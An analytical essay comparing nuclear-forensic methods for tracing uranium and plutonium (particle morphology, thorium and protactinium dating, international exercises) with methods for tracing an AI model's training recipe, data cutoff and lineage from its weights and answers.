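A mill recovers uranium from solution by adding a chemical that precipitates it, or makes it settle out as a solid. Ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and magnesia each produce a different compound with its own crystal shapes. The mill then heats (calcines) the solid to drive off water and gases, and the remaining uranium oxide keeps some features of the original crystals. Temperature and impurities also affect the result, but McDonald, Sentz and colleagues (2023), in *Review of multi-faceted morphologic signatures of actinide process materials*, conclude that the precipitation reaction matters most.

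Small changes in procedure can have large effects. Plants often precipitate plutonium with oxalic acid. If the acid is too concentrated, many crystals start growing at once and all of them stay small. McDonald and colleagues also describe a 1959 experiment in which plutonium oxalate broke apart when it went straight into a furnace at 500 °C, presumably because gases escaped from it so fast. When the same material warmed from room temperature, it held together until someone ground it.

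Enrichment erases these marks because the plant first turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride gas, which has no grains. Converting the enriched gas back into oxide gives the powder new grain shapes, which depend on the conversion process.

A fuel plant then presses the powder into pellets and sinters them, heating them below their melting point until the particles fuse. How much the grains grow and the pores shrink depends on the temperature, the time, the fineness of the powder and the pressing pressure. A pellet may also inherit some structure from the powder's particles, but McDonald and colleagues knew of no published study that had confirmed this.

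### The Munich plutonium and an exercise with two pellets

The plutonium that police seized at Munich airport in 1994 was mixed with 122 grams of uranium. Its particles had several forms under the microscope, which Mayer and Glaser take as a sign of more than one production process. Investigators also compared the plutonium with reference samples from a German plant that made mixed uranium-plutonium fuel. The seized grains were much finer, so they came from a different process. This counts against the German plant as the source, as long as the reference samples covered everything the plant had made.

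The bulk plutonium and its individual particles gave the same purification date. If someone pooled powders from several production lines, those lines probably purified their plutonium at about the same time.

Laboratories have also tried this kind of comparison on samples prepared for the purpose. In the fourth exercise of the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, held in 2014, laboratories received two pellets and a powder, all of low-enriched uranium, and had to judge how similar the three were. *Gamma spectrometry in the ITWG CMX-4 exercise* reports that 16 laboratories analysed the samples. The pellets differed in grain size and porosity, which, according to Keegan and colleagues, suggested a difference in the powder, the pressing or the sintering. Any of these can change the grains, so microscopy alone did not identify the cause, and the laboratories used isotopes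 and ages to investigate the rest of the samples' history.

### Recognising a process from pictures

Experts used to describe particles in words, and two experts could describe the same picture differently. Several groups now train neural networks to do this instead. One difficulty is that the most useful magnification varies. McDonald and colleagues cite oxides from two extraction processes that looked alike at 100,000 times magnification but differed at 25,000. They also cite concentrates from three Australian mines that were easier to tell apart at the higher magnification.

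Johnson, McDonald and Tasdizen (2024), in *Improving uranium oxide pathway discernment and generalizability using contrastive self-supervised learning*, used 4,172 samples from 12 processing routes, each photographed at four magnifications. One network learned, without route labels, to produce similar codes for different pictures of the same sample. A smaller network then learned to assign each code to a route. It identified the correct route for 96.2 percent of the samples, and for 99.0 percent after the training set also included pictures from two other microscopes.

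They also left one route at a time out of the first network's training, and accuracy on the missing route ranged from 70.8 to 100 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second network was given labelled examples of that route, which an investigator with powder from an unknown plant would not have.

*Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (Brown, Nizinski and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. Their network scored 97.9 percent on pictures like those it had trained on. They also gave it pictures of the original materials from a different microscope, and pictures of uranium oxide that had spent up to 60 days in a chamber cycling daily between hot, humid air and cooler, drier air. To recover accuracy, they adjusted one layer of the network using half of the new pictures and tested the network on the other half. This worked fairly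 well for the aged samples, and a network adjusted on samples of one age also improved on younger ones. The gains on pictures from the other microscope were modest.

The 60-day samples were an exception, as adjustments made for other ages hardly helped with them. Brown and colleagues suspect this was because a different scientist had taken those pictures. The network may have adapted to brightness and contrast instead of the surface of the powder. Ageing matters in real cases too. McDonald and colleagues think it probably explains why the Mary Kathleen particles did not match.

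Such classifiers also fail without warning, as Ly, Nizinski and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Non-parametric Density Estimation For Models Predicting Processing History*. Their detector for unfamiliar samples had an average AUROC of at least 0.91 across eight outside datasets. In *Uranium Particle Classification Using Statistical Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks*, Lambert (2025) reached 82 percent on held-out images from a less uniform collection of 1,906 images in 13 classes at 73 magnifications. I expect casework to look more like Lambert's collection than Johnson's.

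Identifying the process route is easier than recovering the settings a plant used. American researchers carried out 76 plutonium precipitations, varying the concentrations, temperature, timing and other conditions according to a statistical plan. In *Investigation of process history and phenomenology of plutonium oxides*, Hainje and colleagues (2022) trained a network to infer the conditions from the particles. It did best on the source of the oxalic acid and on the strike direction, meaning whether the acid was added to the plutonium or the plutonium to the acid. These are choices between alternatives, which are easier to guess and may also leave clearer marks than a few degrees of temperature.

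### What a training recipe consists of

A training recipe is the set of choices that determines how training changes a model's weights. Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of weight tests bore on the Pangu dispute, publish a complete one for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca:

| Setting | What it controls | Value | Possible mark in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
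| Optimizer | The rule that turns errors into changes | AdamW | How the changes spread over the weights |
| Learning rate | The size of each change | 0.00001, constant | Distance from the starting weights |
| Weight decay | How much each update shrinks the weights | 0.01 | Smaller weights |
| Number format | The precision of the arithmetic | bfloat16, 16 bits | Rounded values |
| Data | The examples and the passes through them | 52,000 examples, 3 passes | Distance and direction of the change |
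| Post-training type | What the model learns from | Example answers | Which matrices changed most |

The number format of a model's weights is the easiest mark to read. A bfloat16 number holds only two or three significant decimal digits, and converting the file to a more precise format fills the extra bits with zeros, which leaves the earlier rounding visible. But developers often train with more precise numbers and round them when they save the model, so the file is better evidence of how they saved it than of how they trained it.

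Weight decay shows why the other settings are harder. With learning rate η and decay λ, each AdamW update multiplies every weight by

1 − ηλ

before adding the change that comes from the data. In the Alpaca recipe ηλ is one ten-millionth. Three passes through 52,000 examples in batches of 128 make about 1,220 updates, so decay shrinks the weights by roughly 0.01 percent, which no examiner would notice. Pretraining is different. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.1 and 500,000 updates, a weight that the data never pushed would shrink to under 1 percent of its starting value.

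The shrinkage would be a real mark, but it depends only on the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of updates, so doubling one and halving another leaves it unchanged. An examiner who measured it perfectly still couldn't recover the three numbers.

### The size of each layer

Chen and colleagues look for marks of the training recipe in the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. GhostSpec also uses these values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values of about 6.7 and 2.2, so it stretches one direction three times as much as the other.

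Their measure of a layer is its spectral energy, the sum of the squared singular values. For this matrix the sum is 45 + 5 = 50. It always equals the sum of the squared entries, here 9 + 0 + 16 + 25, so nobody has to compute the singular values at all. They take the square root,

t(W) = √(Σ σᵢ²)

and do this for seven matrices in each layer: the four that control attention and three from the part of the block that includes the input and output matrices W₁ and W₂. Each kind of matrix gives one curve from the bottom of the model to the top. They compare the curves of two models as Yoon and colleagues did in the Pangu dispute, and they call the average correlation Trace.

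The two methods also measure almost the same thing, because a model's weights average nearly zero. The square root of their summed squares is therefore almost the standard deviation times a constant. The curves for the attention matrices should look much like those of Yoon and colleagues, and most of any improvement should come from the other three matrices.

The paper reports results on more than 110 pairs of models, but only 57 are distinct. The rest are the same pairs with slight random noise added. The average Trace score was 0.311 for unrelated pairs and 0.650 for pairs of different sizes from one series. No same-series pair scored above 0.930, while every fine-tuned model scored at least 0.997 with its base.

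Telling same-series pairs from unrelated ones was harder. The published AUROC is 0.850, against 0.655 for the standard-deviation method. The AUROC calculated from the paper's individual scores is about 0.96 for the original models and 0.84 for the noisy copies. With only ten same-series pairs, one odd score can change the AUROC a lot, and several scores are odd. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, while typical weights are around 0.01, so it should change a layer's energy by about one part in ten thousand. Most scores barely moved, but the score between Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029, and the one between Mistral-7B and Mixtral fell from 0.868 to 0.426. Noise that small can't cause such large drops, so something else in the calculation probably changed.

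### Does a developer have a house style?

The singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of one Alibaba model, fall off in a similar way from largest to smallest, while those of Llama-3.1-8B follow a different curve. The two Qwen models share no weights, so the similarity must come from something else Alibaba did the same way in both. That could be the training recipe, the architecture or the data. Models from one series normally share all three, so the experiment can't separate them.

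A single pair's similarity score is also not enough to identify a developer. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B scored 0.451. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.622, higher than six of the ten same-series pairs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure the shape of the singular values and ignore their overall size. They square the singular values, take the larger half, and compare each with the value just below that half:

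α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

Here k is the number of values in the larger half, λᵢ is each of those values, and λ₀ is the value just below them. For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, λ₀ is 2 and α is about 1.96. α is smaller when a few values dominate. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change α, because the ratios between the values stay the same. Shuffling the matrix's hidden units doesn't change α either.

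Using one α per matrix, Zhang and colleagues sorted 128 derived models into eight base families and got 126 right. They also predicted benchmark scores for 499 models by averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the models scored between 23 and 71, and the predictions were off by about 2 points on average. But public collections contain many fine-tuned versions of the same few models, so the three most similar models are probably often close relatives. The method may mostly be identifying a model's family and predicting that family's usual score, rather than measuring the model's quality from its weights.

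Zhang and colleagues also scored Huawei's disputed Pangu Pro MoE. Its similarity to Qwen2.5-14B was 0.91, and its similarity to two other models in the Qwen2.5-14B family was 0.87 and 0.84. Three candidates from outside that family scored 0.30 or less. The team describes Pangu as derived from Qwen, which Huawei denies, and treats the result as a success of the method. But in the team's own tests, Meta's LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which it classes as unrelated, scored 0.92. The Pangu result makes copying somewhat more likely, but it falls well short of settling the dispute.

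### How far fine-tuning turns a matrix

All fine-tuned models have Trace scores close to 1, so Trace can't distinguish one kind of fine-tuning from another. To do that, Chen and colleagues use the directions that a matrix stretches, which can change while the amount of stretching stays the same.

The method takes the 256 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix. These span a flat region of a much larger space, as two arrows span a plane. The method then measures the angles between this region in the base model and the corresponding region in the fine-tuned one. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so one of their angles is zero and only the other measures how far one plane has turned. Two 256-dimensional regions have 256 angles between them, and most stay close to zero after fine-tuning. The method therefore averages the cosines of the three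 largest angles, keeps the three most altered layers for each kind of matrix, and averages over the kinds. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning has not turned the regions.

They tested this subspace alignment by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four nested portions of Alpaca, with every other setting fixed:

| Share of Alpaca | Examples | Updates (approximate) | Alignment with the base |
|---|---|---|---|
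| 10% | 5,200 | 120 | 0.976 |
| 25% | 13,000 | 300 | 0.935 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 610 | 0.903 |
| 100% | 52,000 | 1,220 | 0.889 |

Alignment falls steadily as the data grows. This is the paper's closest match to the plutonium precipitations, a controlled experiment in which only one setting changes. But each run made three passes over its data, so ten times the data also meant ten times the updates. The score may depend on the length of training, and a developer who made thirty passes over the small dataset might get much the same score.

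The evidence that different kinds of post-training leave different marks is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared three methods, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed the directions little. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, mostly turned the attention matrix labelled Q. RAFT, which trains a model on the best of its own answers, mostly affected the matrices outside attention. If these patterns held for other models, an examiner could work out the method from which matrices had changed.

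Their other results give little support for that. Two models trained with DPO from the same base scored 0.957 and 0.992, a bigger difference than the one between PPO (0.975) and RAFT (0.961). Three versions of Qwen3-14B, two trained on example answers and one by reinforcement learning, all scored between 0.356 and 0.360.

Other kinds of processing also lower the score. Storing Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits per weight gave a score of 0.357, almost the same as the retrained Qwen3-14B models. An examiner with only the score could mistake compression for long post-training, although the file's number format would usually reveal the compression.

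### Reference runs and how quickly they age

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues recover an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule or a token count from any model. Chen's experiments show that some settings leave a measurable trace when everything else is known. To infer an unknown recipe, researchers would have to train many models with varied settings, as the plutonium chemists did with their 76 precipitations, and then recover the settings of held-out models. This is affordable with small models. Whether the results would carry over to a frontier model is doubtful, for the same reason that classifiers trained on fresh laboratory powder have trouble with aged samples.

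Neither a grain size nor an alignment score means much without samples of known history to compare it with. An analyst can compare a powder with examples of each process without having the batch it came from. Subspace alignment, however, measures the change from one particular base model, so the examiner must have that model's weights.

Training recipes also change faster than uranium chemistry. In the 1960s, chemists were already describing the appearance of oxides made by the peroxide route, which mills still use. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and published its report on Qwen3 in May 2025. On Trace, pairs of Qwen models from the same generation averaged 0.60, pairs from different generations averaged 0.48, and unrelated models averaged 0.31. About two fifths of the similarity above the unrelated baseline was therefore lost in eight months, though this estimate is rough because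 each Qwen average rests on only four pairs. A library of recipe signatures would need new reference models with almost every release, and only the developers know for certain which recipe each release used.

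## Can a finished model be dated as uranium can?

An examiner can date purified uranium without a reference library, using a method called radiochronometry. Laboratories used it to date the Ruse and Paris powders.

In 2002 the European Commission's nuclear laboratory in Karlsruhe received a cube of uranium metal weighing 2.4 kilograms. German physicists had planned a wartime reactor around 664 such cubes, and five were missing at the end of the war. The laboratory found that the metal had been purified in September 1943, give or take half a year. According to Keegan and colleagues, the date and shape together strongly suggest that the cube came from that programme.

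### The thorium clock

Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years and decays into thorium-230, which has a half-life of about 75,700 years. The decay constant λ, the fraction of atoms that decay each year, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life. It is 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for uranium-234 and 9.16 × 10⁻⁶ for thorium-230.

Let U and T be the numbers of uranium-234 and thorium-230 atoms. Thorium gains an atom whenever a uranium-234 atom decays, and loses atoms through its own decay:

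dT/dt = λ₂₃₄U − λ₂₃₀T

If purification left no thorium, the ratio R = T/U after t years is

R = λ₂₃₄ / (λ₂₃₀ − λ₂₃₄) × (1 − e^(−(λ₂₃₀ − λ₂₃₄)t))

Solving for t gives the age equation in Gaffney, Eppich and colleagues (2016), in *Radiochronometry for Nuclear Forensics*:

t = 1 / (λ₂₃₄ − λ₂₃₀) × ln(1 + R(λ₂₃₄ − λ₂₃₀) / λ₂₃₄)

Over a few decades hardly any of the new thorium decays, so the formula reduces to R ≈ λ₂₃₄t. Thorium builds up by about 2.8 atoms a year for every million atoms of uranium-234, so a ratio of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an age of about 20 years.

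Kayzar and Williams (2015), in *Developing 226Ra and 227Ac age-dating techniques for nuclear forensics*, checked the method on a uranium standard purified on 8 January 1959. They found 9.182 × 10¹¹ thorium-230 atoms and 5.725 × 10¹⁵ uranium-234 atoms per gram of solution. The ratio of 1.60 × 10⁻⁴ gives an age of 56.8 years, which puts the purification in May 1958. That is about eight months too early, which is more than the stated error of 135 days. They suggest that the 1959 purification left a little thorium behind.

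The calculated age is right only if purification removed all the thorium and the sample has since been a closed system, meaning that only decay has changed the amounts of uranium and thorium. If purification left a thorium-to-uranium ratio of R₀, the calculated age is too high by R₀/λ₂₃₄. A leftover ratio of 1 × 10⁻⁵ adds about 3.5 years whether the material is five or fifty years old, so the error matters most for young material. Gaffney and colleagues show that standards generally date slightly too old because of leftover thorium.

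### One piece of metal, two dates

In 2010, for its third exercise, the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group sent laboratories two pieces of highly enriched uranium metal, with an invented story about two separate seizures at a border crossing. The metal came from two hollow logs that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had cast from scrap of unknown age, one in May 2003 and the other in January 2004.

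The thorium clock dated the metal to May 2003, which matched the casting of the first log. A second clock, which uses the decay of uranium-235 into protactinium-231, dated the same metal to 1976.

Casting caused the discrepancy. Thorium melts at 1,750 °C and protactinium at 1,562 °C, according to Keegan and colleagues. In the molten uranium, the thorium formed solid specks that floated to the top, and the sample came from lower down. The protactinium stayed in the uranium. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that a billion of its atoms produce only about one protactinium atom a year, so about 27 leftover protactinium atoms per billion were enough to put the clocks 27 years apart.

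Kayzar and Williams later measured both pieces again, adding clocks based on radium and actinium, which form further along the same decay chains:

| Clock | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Known casting date | May 2003 | January 2004 |
| Thorium-230 from uranium-234 | August 2003 | May 2004 |
| Radium-226 from uranium-238 | August 2001 | April 2002 |
| Actinium-227 from uranium-235 | January 1987 | October 1986 |
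| Protactinium-231 from uranium-235 | August 1977 | April 1975 |

The clocks give different dates because casting removed each element to a different extent. It removed most of the radium along with the thorium but left some protactinium, which continued to decay into actinium. When Kayzar and Williams allowed for this, the actinium dates moved to within eight months of the casting dates.

The thorium dates are three and four months too late, although their stated errors are less than a month. Thorium may have stuck to the walls of the vials in which the laboratory had kept the dissolved samples since 2010. This loss would break the closed-system assumption and make the uranium look younger.

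An examiner with only the protactinium clock would have searched for a plant that purified uranium in the 1970s. If the casting removed no protactinium, those dates are roughly an average for the scrap's last chemical purification, and if it removed some, the true average is earlier. With both clocks, the examiner can see that the metal has been through more than one process. The impurities supported this, because the metal contained both zirconium and erbium, and foundries use each to coat moulds but rarely use them together.

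In the 2014 exercise with fuel pellets, the two clocks agreed. Kristo, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Radiochronometry in the CMX-4 Exercise*, report that for one pellet the thorium clock gave February 2002 and the protactinium clock April 2002, with overlapping errors. A partial purification would be very unlikely to remove the right amount of each element for both clocks to give the same date, so the agreement is good evidence that the purification was complete.

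The date fits the uranium's enrichment in February 2002 better than the pressing of the pellet that September. Thorium and protactinium stay in the cylinder when the uranium gas leaves, but pressing and heating a pellet doesn't separate them from the uranium.

Dates can also be wrong because a laboratory measured badly. The laboratories' thorium dates for this pellet ran from June 2000 to September 2009. The two extremes came from laboratories that counted radioactive decays instead of atoms with a mass spectrometer. One of these laboratories purified its thorium again after the exercise and then got ages comparable to the mass spectrometry results.

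### What a model has instead of decay

A file of weights doesn't change while it sits on a disk, so an examiner can't measure how long ago training ended. But people write about an unexpected death or an election result only after it happens, so a model's answers to questions about dated events give some evidence of when its developer collected the training text.

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Users can also ask the model for its cutoff or estimate it by testing the model's knowledge, and the three dates often differ.

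*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. One asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The test leaves out questions that a model could answer in advance, such as the date of a scheduled holiday. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

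| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

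The table's largest disagreement is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. OpenAI's date could still be correct, because a developer can include some text from 2024 but too little for the model to learn much about that year's news.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model may correspond to two stages of training. For Claude Sonnet 4, they propose initial pretraining on text up to early 2023, followed by more selective updates. I doubt this explains the first drop. At least a dozen models in their results, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023, and the companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may become harder at that point, or the companies may share a public source of web text that contains less material from then on.

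Refusals also make a model harder to date. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29 percent of the questions about events before February 2023, 47 percent of those about the next period and 95 percent of those about events after December 2024. Developers train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and a model that declines gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. The test therefore can't always distinguish the date when the training data ends from the date when the refusals start.

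### Fitting a model to successive versions of a page

*LLMLagBench* builds on an earlier method. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from an effective cutoff, which can differ for each source in the training data. To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they took 5,000 of its most edited articles, downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's version each model predicted best.

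Their measure is perplexity. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of perplexities and averaged the rest. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average.

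The method worked well on models with a simple history. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all trained on the Pile, which contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three best fitted the Wikipedia versions from that month. The RedPajama models trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but best fitted versions from 2019, about four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, because many pages stay online for years without changing. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but versions of an article that differ slightly often survive, so one fresh copy of Wikipedia is outnumbered by older copies from other sites. FalconRW's developers had excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still fitted the versions from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied the articles.

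This test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which many online services don't provide. The news questions need only the model's answers, but the service must not let the model search the web, because a model with a search tool isn't a closed system and can answer questions about events that happened long after its training ended.

### What a correct answer proves

If a model can describe an unpredictable event without looking it up, some of its training took place after that event. If it can't, that is almost no evidence of when it was trained, because its developer may have left the event out of the training data or included too little about it for the model to learn. Archaeologists reason the same way about a coin found in a layer of soil. The layer can't be older than the coin but can be much younger, and the absence of a coin doesn't date the layer.

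A single correct answer is weak evidence, because models guess. Pęzik and colleagues found that one model received full marks on 20 of 252 answers (8 percent) about events after its cutoff, some through lucky guesses and others through scoring errors. At that rate, a model with no knowledge of the events would get full marks on three questions chosen in advance about once in 2,000 tries, if the results are independent.

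A model's ignorance of recent events is weak evidence of when it was trained. Historians want models without hindsight, so several teams have pretrained models only on text from before a chosen year. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes Ranke-4B, a family of "time-locked" models. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. An examiner who dated TypewriterLM's training by the last event it knows would be wrong by more than a century.

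These models also show how hard it is to keep later text out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. Answers from an earlier, smaller version clearly drew on text about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The larger one can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers had tried to filter out such text, but these answers show that some of the training data dates from the late 1940s or later. That correctly sets an earliest possible date for the training, but the model was actually trained more than 70 years after that date.

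A Chinese example shows the opposite failure, in which later text leaves no sign. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. The first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When given the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next one.

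Liu then dated the books again, cleaned them and trained a new model. A search of the cleaned collection still found later material, including prefaces from 1914 and 1921 and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic. Liu's tests of the new model revealed none of this material, so a model trained on text from the 1920s appeared, from its answers, to contain nothing from after 1840.

### Why a measured cutoff is rarely sharp

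Liu also measured where the new model's knowledge fades, using an official history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history records events year by year and was not in the training data. For each decade, Liu divided the model's surprisal per character by that of a modern model on the same passages. The ratio was 0.88 for the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the history. The rise is gradual and begins well before 1840.

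This is because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of Liu's collection stop at 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. Liu tested this explanation by training three smaller models on collections that ended at different points. Adding the later court records cut the excess surprise at events after 1840 by about half.

Modern models probably have the same lag. People keep writing about a year's events long after the year ends, so a text collection that stops in July 2024 contains far less about June 2024 than about June 2022. This alone would make a measured cutoff earlier than the stated one.

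A model's surprise can also rise too late to mark its cutoff. Levine and colleagues measured their 1930 model's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose after the cutoff, but most strongly for events of the 1950s and 1960s. A strike or treaty in 1932 may look much like one in 1928, but satellites and computers have little precedent in text from before the cutoff.

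Asking a model about the present is a less reliable way to date it than either method. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that Levine's model, when asked who is president of the United States, may answer Herbert Hoover, which fits 1930, or James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

### Comparing the errors of the two clocks

Dating uranium by its thorium and dating a model by its knowledge both tend to give a date that is too early. Uranium looks older than it is when purification leaves some thorium behind. A model looks older when its training data contains old copies of documents or little coverage of recent events, or when it refuses to answer questions. Either date can also be moved later, by purifying old uranium again, which removes the thorium, or by training an old model on recent news.

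Complete purification removes all the thorium, and with it any sign of the earlier date in that clock, whereas further training adds new knowledge and usually leaves most of the old in place. If a developer trains a model on text up to 2023 and later trains it further on a small amount of text from 2025, the model may know 2023 well, 2024 poorly and parts of 2025, and an examiner could see the gap.

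A developer can make a model appear older by withholding recent text, as the historical models show, and this can be inexpensive. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) estimates that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 would have cost about $1,440 in commercial computing. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 is cheaper but doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it relates indirectly to the question.

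The sizes of the errors are hard to compare, because an examiner can correct the uranium date if the leftover thorium is known, but nobody has an equation that turns a score on news questions into a training date. For open-weight models, the release date at least sets a latest possible date. Knowledge of events in August 2023 and a release in August 2025 would place the last pretraining of gpt-oss-120b in a two-year window, or a shorter one if OpenAI's stated cutoff is right. By comparison, the most precise laboratory in the 2014 exercise gave a thorium date for the pellet with an error of 34 days.

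### Several clocks in one model

Uranium and trained models both have several clocks, uranium because casting and purification affect each element differently, and models because developers make their parts at different times, often from other people's material.

The tokenizer may be the oldest part of a model. Instella-MoE, from 2026, uses the tokenizer from DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, and the text used to build its vocabulary must be older still. A borrowed tokenizer therefore helps little in dating the weights.

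The pretrained base has its own date, which later stages can leave unchanged. Pęzik and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.1 and found the last drop for each in July 2024, although V3.1 came out in August 2025. Similarly, casting left the protactinium in the Y-12 metal in place. The models' self-reported cutoffs were September 2023 for V3, July 2024 for R1 and October 2023 for V3.1, which suggests that such answers depend more on post-training, or on chance, than on the data.

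Post-training can leave signs of a much later date than a model's knowledge suggests. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, to judge their 1930 model's answers during training, then trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version came out of this stage answering in numbered lists like those in modern web articles, although its knowledge dated to about 1930.

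Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by training TypewriterLM's chat versions only on answers assembled from the words of pre-1913 documents. The architecture still shows that the model is modern, because it uses grouped-query attention, a way of saving memory published in 2023. Like a known event, a published technique sets an earliest date, unless the developer invented the technique earlier and kept it secret.

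An examiner can learn about a model's history when different dating methods give different dates. Suppose a company says it pretrained a new model in 2026, but the model's answers include no facts from after 2023 and are written in a style that became common in 2026. The company may have fine-tuned an old base model and called it new, or it may have pretrained a new model on an old dataset. The dates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the model's weights with those of suspected base models from 2023 and 2024 could.

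### Which of two related models came first?

Sometimes the order matters more than the date. If two companies' models have closely matching weights and each company accuses the other of copying, an examiner needs to know which model descends from which.

For uranium, comparing dates is easier than establishing them. Gaffney and colleagues point out that the two assumptions matter only when the analyst wants a true date. If two pieces come from one uniform batch and have stayed closed, they have the same ratio of thorium to uranium, however much thorium the plant left in the batch. In the third exercise, the thorium dates of the two logs were nine months apart, enough to show that the logs came from different batches.

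The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. Comparing three related models helps a little. Suppose the distance is 3 from model A to model B, 4 from B to C, and 5 from A to C. These distances form a right triangle with the right angle at B. Separate rounds of fine-tuning usually change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the triangle suggests that B lies between A and C in the family. But the distances don't show whether A is the parent of B and B of C, C is the parent of B and B of A, or B is the parent of both.

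*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) presents MoTHer, a method that also estimates which of two related models descends from the other. It uses distances between weights to find likely relatives, then measures how common extreme weight values are in each model. Extreme values become more common during pretraining and less common during fine-tuning, so if two models differ by some fine-tuning, the one with fewer extreme weights is probably the descendant. The method then builds the family tree that best fits the distances and directions.

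The rule reverses between the two stages, so the examiner must already know whether the later model came from further pretraining or from fine-tuning. The method also assumes that each model has a single parent, which is false for merged models. Testing both models on recent events can help, because if only one answers correctly, its training data probably ended later. But this test can fail if a copier fine-tunes the older model on recent news, or if a developer fine-tunes its own model on mathematics problems that contain no dates.

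A developer that kept its shuffled training data can also test whether the other model remembers the last documents in it best. Dated checkpoints like Upstage's would be even stronger evidence.

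## Can the signatures be copied, edited or forged?

Dated checkpoints, thorium ages and lineage scores are good evidence only if nobody has tampered with them. A smuggler may want to hide where uranium came from, and a company that has taken another company's model may want to hide having done so, or even claim to be the victim.

### Exact copies

Laboratories destroy part of a uranium sample to measure it. In *UO2 microstructural evolutions induced by Ni, Mo, and W dopants*, Adorno Lopes, Ulrich and colleagues dissolved samples of fuel pellets in hot nitric acid, added hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid when that didn't work, and heated what remained in a microwave digester. Some samples still left a solid residue. The Paris powder weighed only half a gram, which limited how many laboratories could test it. Laboratories that share material measure different pieces of it, so when they disagree,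 as they did by nine years over the age of one fuel pellet, they have to work out whether the difference comes from the material or the method.

A model has neither problem. Any number of laboratories can examine all the weights as often as they like, and the accused company's experts can repeat every test. They can compare hashes to check that they all have the same file. Common hashes are 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If an investigator publishes the hash on the day of a seizure, anyone with the file can check whether it has changed since. A different hash doesn't prove that the weights changed, though, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

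Exact copying also removes evidence that investigators would have in a nuclear case. Uranium found in a smuggler's car is missing from somewhere, and a plant's stock records may show the loss. The quantity is also informative. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, so a few grams are at most a sample of what a seller might have. When someone copies a model, the original stays in place, so nothing is missing, and a single copy is enough to use the whole model.

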